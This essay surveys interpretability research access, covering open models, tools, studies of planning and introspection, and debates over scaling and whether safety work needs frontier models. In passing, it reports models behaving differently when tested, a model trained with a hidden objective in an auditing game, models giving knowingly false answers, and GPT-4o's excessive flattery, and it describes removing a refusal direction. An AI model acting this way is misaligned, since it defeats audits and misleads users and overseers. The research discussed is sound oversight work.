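*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) borrows terms from software testing to describe levels of access to AI systems. With black-box access, users can send a system inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, they can also see its weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune it. Grey-box access lies in between and might include next-token probabilities. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which is information about how the developers built and deployed the system.

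| Access | What the researcher has | Research it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | The public service, sometimes with token probabilities | Tests of behaviour, altered prompts, questions to the model about itself |
| Open weights | Every weight and activation | Probes, patching, steering, dictionaries, attribution graphs |
| Work inside a company | The same for unreleased models, plus training data and earlier snapshots | Comparing a model with its earlier versions, tracing a behaviour to training examples |

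*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least text access, partly because it works on any kind of model and shows how the system would behave in practice. It shows this only if the model behaves the same way during an audit as it does elsewhere, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not have done so. Text access also reveals little about why a model behaves as it does. In Anthropic's auditing game, the team that could only exchange text with the model failed to find its hidden objective.

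Open weights allow almost every interpretability method, but they rarely come with the training data. Anthropic's researchers needed the data to explain why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, and they needed an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 to see which features training had strengthened. Outsiders can do similar work only on the few models whose developers publish such data and snapshots.

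A company could narrow the gap without publishing its model's weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes "de facto white-box" access, which lets outsiders run any experiment on the model indirectly but does not let them copy the weights.

### What outsiders could study

For several years, most outside research on circuits in language models used GPT-2. Larger open models followed, and Google later released ready-made dictionaries of features for its own open models.

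| Year | Release | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 124 million to 1.5 billion |
| 2023 | Pythia (EleutherAI, a non-profit group) | 70 million to 12 billion |
| 2023 | Llama (Meta) | 7 to 65 billion |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 8 to 405 billion |
| 2024 | Gemma 2, with the Gemma Scope dictionaries (Google) | 2 to 27 billion |
| 2025 | Gemma 3, with the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries (Google) | 270 million to 27 billion |

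Access also depended on software. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, provides versions of open models with built-in points where researchers can read or change activations. It works well for models that fit on one machine, but the largest models don't fit. One with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte of graphics memory, spread over many processors.

Most interpretability researchers kept studying weak models after better ones became available. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The paper attributed this partly to engineering difficulties, but it was also introducing a service to remove them. Some researchers may have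 had questions that a small model could answer.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that keeps large models such as Llama 3.1 405B running on shared computers. Researchers write experiments for it with a library called NNsight. For example, an experiment can set three neurons in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 so that the model outputs "lie" instead of "truth". NNsight turns the code into a description of the changes and sends it to NDIF, which makes the changes while running the model, then returns the results. Several researchers can share one copy of a model without loading it themselves.

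Dictionaries were another obstacle, because training them takes far more resources than making a steering vector. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, published on 19 December 2025, announced two kinds of dictionary, sparse autoencoders and transcoders, for every layer of every Gemma 3 model. Producing them required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters in total. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, each autoencoder also came in a version adapted to the chat model.

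Even this release had limits. The largest dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) have about a million features, compared with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet. Google trained cross-layer transcoders, the kind that Anthropic used on Haiku, only for the models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Each feature in such a transcoder writes to its own layer and every later one, so a model with L layers needs L(L + 1)/2 sets of output weights. The 1-billion-parameter model, with 26 layers, needs 351 sets, while the largest model, with 62 layers, needs 1,953 larger sets.

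By mid-2026, outsiders could try most of the companies' published methods without building them from scratch. The website Neuronpedia hosted dictionaries for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Alibaba contributed *Qwen-Scope*, which has 14 groups of autoencoders for seven of Alibaba's models. In June 2026, Neuronpedia added a tool that displayed over 36,000 attention heads from 37 models. Neuronpedia also reported that circuit-tracer, Anthropic's open library for attribution graphs, worked on Gemma 3. Anthropic published its code for natural language autoencoders and offered a public demonstration of them for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

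### The same circuits in larger models

If a circuit changed completely with model size, researchers who studied small models would learn little about large ones. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested whether circuits change this way. They used the Pythia models, whose developers had published 154 snapshots of each, and followed the circuits for four simple tasks, including the one with Mary and John, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

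In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and name movers after 2 to 8 billion. Some heads later lost their role and others took over, but the algorithm stayed much the same. Larger models generally implemented it with more components. Heads that suppress copying worked against the right answer in GPT-2's circuit, but in Pythia's they helped by suppressing the wrong name.

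This is good evidence that work on small models can carry over to larger ones. But the researchers chose tasks that small models can do, and all but the weakest model ended up about equally good at them. Abilities that only large models have might work quite differently.

### Looking for planned rhymes in open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *What's the plan?* that nobody outside Anthropic could reproduce the original experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhymes, because the model is closed and the method is complex and expensive. They used ordinary steering vectors to look for planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

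The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 opening lines for each of ten rhyme sounds. To steer a model from one sound to another, they calculated its average activation near the end of the lines for each sound and subtracted the first average from the second. They then added 1.5 times the difference at a single token of a new opening line. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

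A model could switch from "sing" to "light" without planning, by looking back for the rhyme sound when it reaches the end of the line. Maar and colleagues therefore tested whether the earlier words already led towards the rhyme. They removed the last word from the second line of each couplet and had the model complete the line without seeing the first. Every model returned to the original rhyme sound more often than chance. A shared topic could explain part of this, because a line about birds may well end in "sing" anyway. But steering also changed the middle of the second line when the first line stayed the same, which a shared topic can't explain.

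In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard, counting a model as planning only if it represents a particular word in advance and that representation causes both the word itself and earlier words that suit it. Their simplest test was the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" if the model is going to write "accountant". Of five Qwen3 models, the two smallest always chose "a", and only the one with 14 billion parameters was reliable. In a similar test with numbers, some of the smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

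The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did have features for the planned word. When Hanna and Ameisen made these features five times as active, the models chose "an" much more often. On couplets, the larger Qwen models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but seldom chose the other words in the line to fit it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for Haiku's couplet about the carrot. Gemma 2 2B completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but suppressing the features for "habit" did not change the words before it.

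Maar and colleagues tested Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models too, so the disagreement must come partly from the tests. A rhyme sound is a less specific target than a particular word, and an average over a thousand couplets can reveal an effect too weak to show up in one. The weaker claim, that the coming rhyme affects the line, has therefore held up in small open models, but the stronger claim, that a model picks "rabbit" and builds a line to reach it, has not clearly held up. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's size, so nobody outside the company can tell whether size is the reason.

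### Introspection in open models

Lindsey's introspection experiments were easier to repeat, since they need only a steering vector and a question. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) counts at least five groups that began studying the subject within months. The effect appeared in several open models, but Lederman and Mahowald found it highly sensitive to the prompt and had to revise their interpretation of one of their control experiments.

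In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector into an earlier turn of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They removed the vector before asking about it, so the model could not be reacting to an ongoing change. The model's answers gave almost no sign that it had noticed the injection, since the probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. The logit lens, however, showed a clear signal around layer 60 of 64, which faded in the last few layers. Adding a document on how a model might access its earlier activations raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9% with an injection, but to only 0.8% without. An outsider with only text access would have seen the near-identical initial answers but not the logit lens signal, and might well have stopped there.

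The same document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B, lowering its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Larger models did not give more consistent results.

Open models also let researchers study where the ability to notice injections comes from. Macar and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, used OLMo 3.1 32B because its developers had published a version from each stage of training. The version trained only to predict text often reported an injection whether or not there was one. Fine-tuning on example answers did not help. The ability appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. The researchers then repeated DPO in different ways.

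| Further training of the fine-tuned model | Detection rate minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Fine-tuning on the better answers only | −13.5 |
| DPO on pairs of answers | +14.4 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The comparison between better and worse answers therefore seems to matter more than the better answers themselves. No one without access to Claude's intermediate versions could learn this from Lindsey's experiments on it. Lindsey had found that injections worked best about two-thirds of the way through Opus 4.1. In Gemma 3 27B, the best layer was about 60% of the way through, so the two models are at least roughly alike.

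### Findings that started outside the companies

Anthropic's team also built on work by outside researchers, who had introduced single-pair steering and the logit lens and found features for known and unknown names. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction in open chat models that controls whether they refuse requests. When Macar's group removed this direction from Gemma 3 27B, the model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%.

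Test recognition has been harder to study outside, because models that researchers deliberately train to show it are only a partial substitute.

### Olah's forecast that concepts would get clearer

In 2019 Olah expected larger models to be easier to interpret, up to a point. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which Evan Hubinger wrote after many conversations with him, describes this view. The simplest models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are hard to understand because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and rely on confused substitutes. As models improve further, their concepts get clearer. Olah's example was that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Somewhere around human level, he expected the concepts to remain clear but become alien to people.

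Neel Nanda doubted that this applied to language. In an exchange quoted in *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, he pointed out that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, "which is completely unlike images". The post's author replied that one-layer models might be in the easy early part of the curve and current language models still in the hard part. That reply could be right, but it makes the forecast hard to test, because any large model that is hard to read can count as not yet large enough.

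Olah then commented that he had drawn the curve for a talk in about 2017, based on a vague intuition from image models, including small ones for recognising handwritten digits. The digit models with no hidden layer were easy to understand, and those with one were very hard. He now listed other possible explanations. Weaker models might overfit their training data or store more features in superposition, or the pattern might be peculiar to vision. For language models, he thought superposition was the main influence, because their features tend to be rarer. Another commenter suggested separating the share of a model's abilities that people understand from the number they understand, since the share could keep falling with size while the number rises.

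### How interpretability has varied with size

The most careful test, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), compared nine image models with 6.8 to 89 million parameters. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly activate a neuron, then judged which of two new photographs would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 neurons.

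When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither larger models nor more training data helped. The newest designs scored slightly below InceptionV1, the oldest network in the study. The 80% figure also makes all the networks look easier to interpret than they are, because accuracy fell sharply when the researchers chose photographs with less extreme activations.

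This result counts against the forecast that networks would keep getting easier to interpret as they grew. It doesn't test the improvement Olah had seen from AlexNet to InceptionV1, because the study started with InceptionV1. It also covers only single neurons, and a network could represent clear concepts as directions in activation space even if each neuron responds to a mix of concepts.

In language models, the effect of size depends on the interpretability method. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) tested ways of identifying which example in a prompt showed a model what rule to follow. Gradient-based methods tended to work worse in larger models, while asking the model worked better. Asking became less reliable as the prompt included more examples, so it can't fully replace the other methods.

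Some evidence supports Olah's idea that better models have cleaner concepts. The post about his curve included a guess that GPT-2 was too small to treat "cheese" and "fromage" as the same thing, and that a larger model would. Anthropic later found that translations of a text share more features in Haiku than in a smaller model. A concept that no longer depends on one language is clearer in the sense Olah meant, even if it has become harder to trace what the model does with it.

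*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes models whose training forces them to use concepts that people can understand. All four of the paper's measures of interpretability improved with more computing power, and trends from small versions predicted the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model to within 0.11. This suggests that larger models need not be harder to interpret, but most companies sell models that aren't trained this way.

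### Are superhuman concepts alien?

Chess offers a test of the last part of the forecast, because DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game entirely by playing itself and became far stronger than any person. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that probes could predict many human chess concepts from its activations. These concepts appeared during a period of training when its knowledge of openings was also developing quickly.

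Probes for human concepts can't find concepts that humans lack. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for concepts that were present in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. The researchers turned each concept into chess puzzles, with AlphaZero's calculations as explanations, and gave them to four top grandmasters. All four did better on similar positions after studying the puzzles, so humans can learn at least some of these unfamiliar concepts. However, the researchers had kept only concepts they could teach to another AI system, so they would have excluded any unteachable ones before the grandmasters saw them. They also searched only for concepts represented as directions in the network's activations.

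### Why Olah wanted the largest models

By 2021 Olah had another reason to work on large models, besides hoping that they would be clearer. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he explained why Anthropic, then a company of 17 people, intended to build them. He thought that other developers would build ever larger models anyway and that these would differ in kind from small ones. Some of the largest already gave false answers to questions they could demonstrably answer correctly. Researchers couldn't study this behavior in models that struggled to say anything coherent.

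Olah estimated that safety researchers who wait for other people's models work one to three years behind, and he called research that is always catching up "a losing game". He thought universities would be furthest behind. Even a team inside a company might lose six months to a year if it did not work closely with the people training the models, because large models need special software and few people know how to run them.

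He also argued that people who believe large models are too dangerous to build would need convincing evidence to persuade the world to stop, and he saw no way to get it without working on such models. He accepted that another developer might intensify a race, but thought that research on the right models could be so much more effective that it outweighed the harm. He gave the ratio of 20 to 1 only as an illustration.

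Olah said in the same interview that a few organisations could train large models and many other people could study them, as astronomers share a space telescope.

### Does safety research need ever more capable models?

The best evidence for Olah's position came four years later, when researchers saw the first substantial case of a model recognising that it was being tested and behaving differently. Studying GPT-2 would not have shown what this looks like. The Qwen3 results also support him. The mechanism for choosing "an" before "accountant" was unreliable in models below 14 billion parameters, so a researcher limited to the smallest models would have concluded that they do not plan.

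The argument for continuing to study existing models is that researchers have explained so little of them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more. The gap is even wider because most of the features in Anthropic's largest dictionary were dead. Attribution graphs explained only a minority of the responses the team examined in Haiku, and even the GPT-2 circuit for Mary and John is incomplete. Amodei also thought that academics could study much of this without huge computing resources.

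The rhyme studies strengthen that case, because researchers found signs of planning in models with a billion parameters, and did so only after work on Haiku had shown where to look. But Gemma 3 and Qwen3 came out after Haiku, and their developers had better data and training methods than were available for GPT-2. The studies show that researchers can now investigate planning in small models, but not that they could have done so in 2020.

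Amodei thought interpretability might become a reliable way to diagnose models within 5 to 10 years, but that extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He therefore did not conclude that research on existing models was enough. He wanted to speed up interpretability and gain time, for example through export controls that would let the United States use part of its lead to work on safety. The years of interpretability work remaining are a reason to slow down if unexplained models are already in use, but also to hurry if stronger models are coming regardless.

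The two sides are partly describing different tasks. Discovering that a model recognises when it is being tested requires a model that does so, probably one of the most capable. Macar's group was better off studying how introspection arises in OLMo, whose training stages were public, than in a stronger closed model. Only a model's developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can check that particular model before release, and checking a similar open model is no substitute.

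Even developers with access to the newest models have not always been helped by interpretability. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gave the example of GPT-4o, which began to flatter its users excessively after an update. OpenAI had complete access to the model, but people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit or feature responsible.
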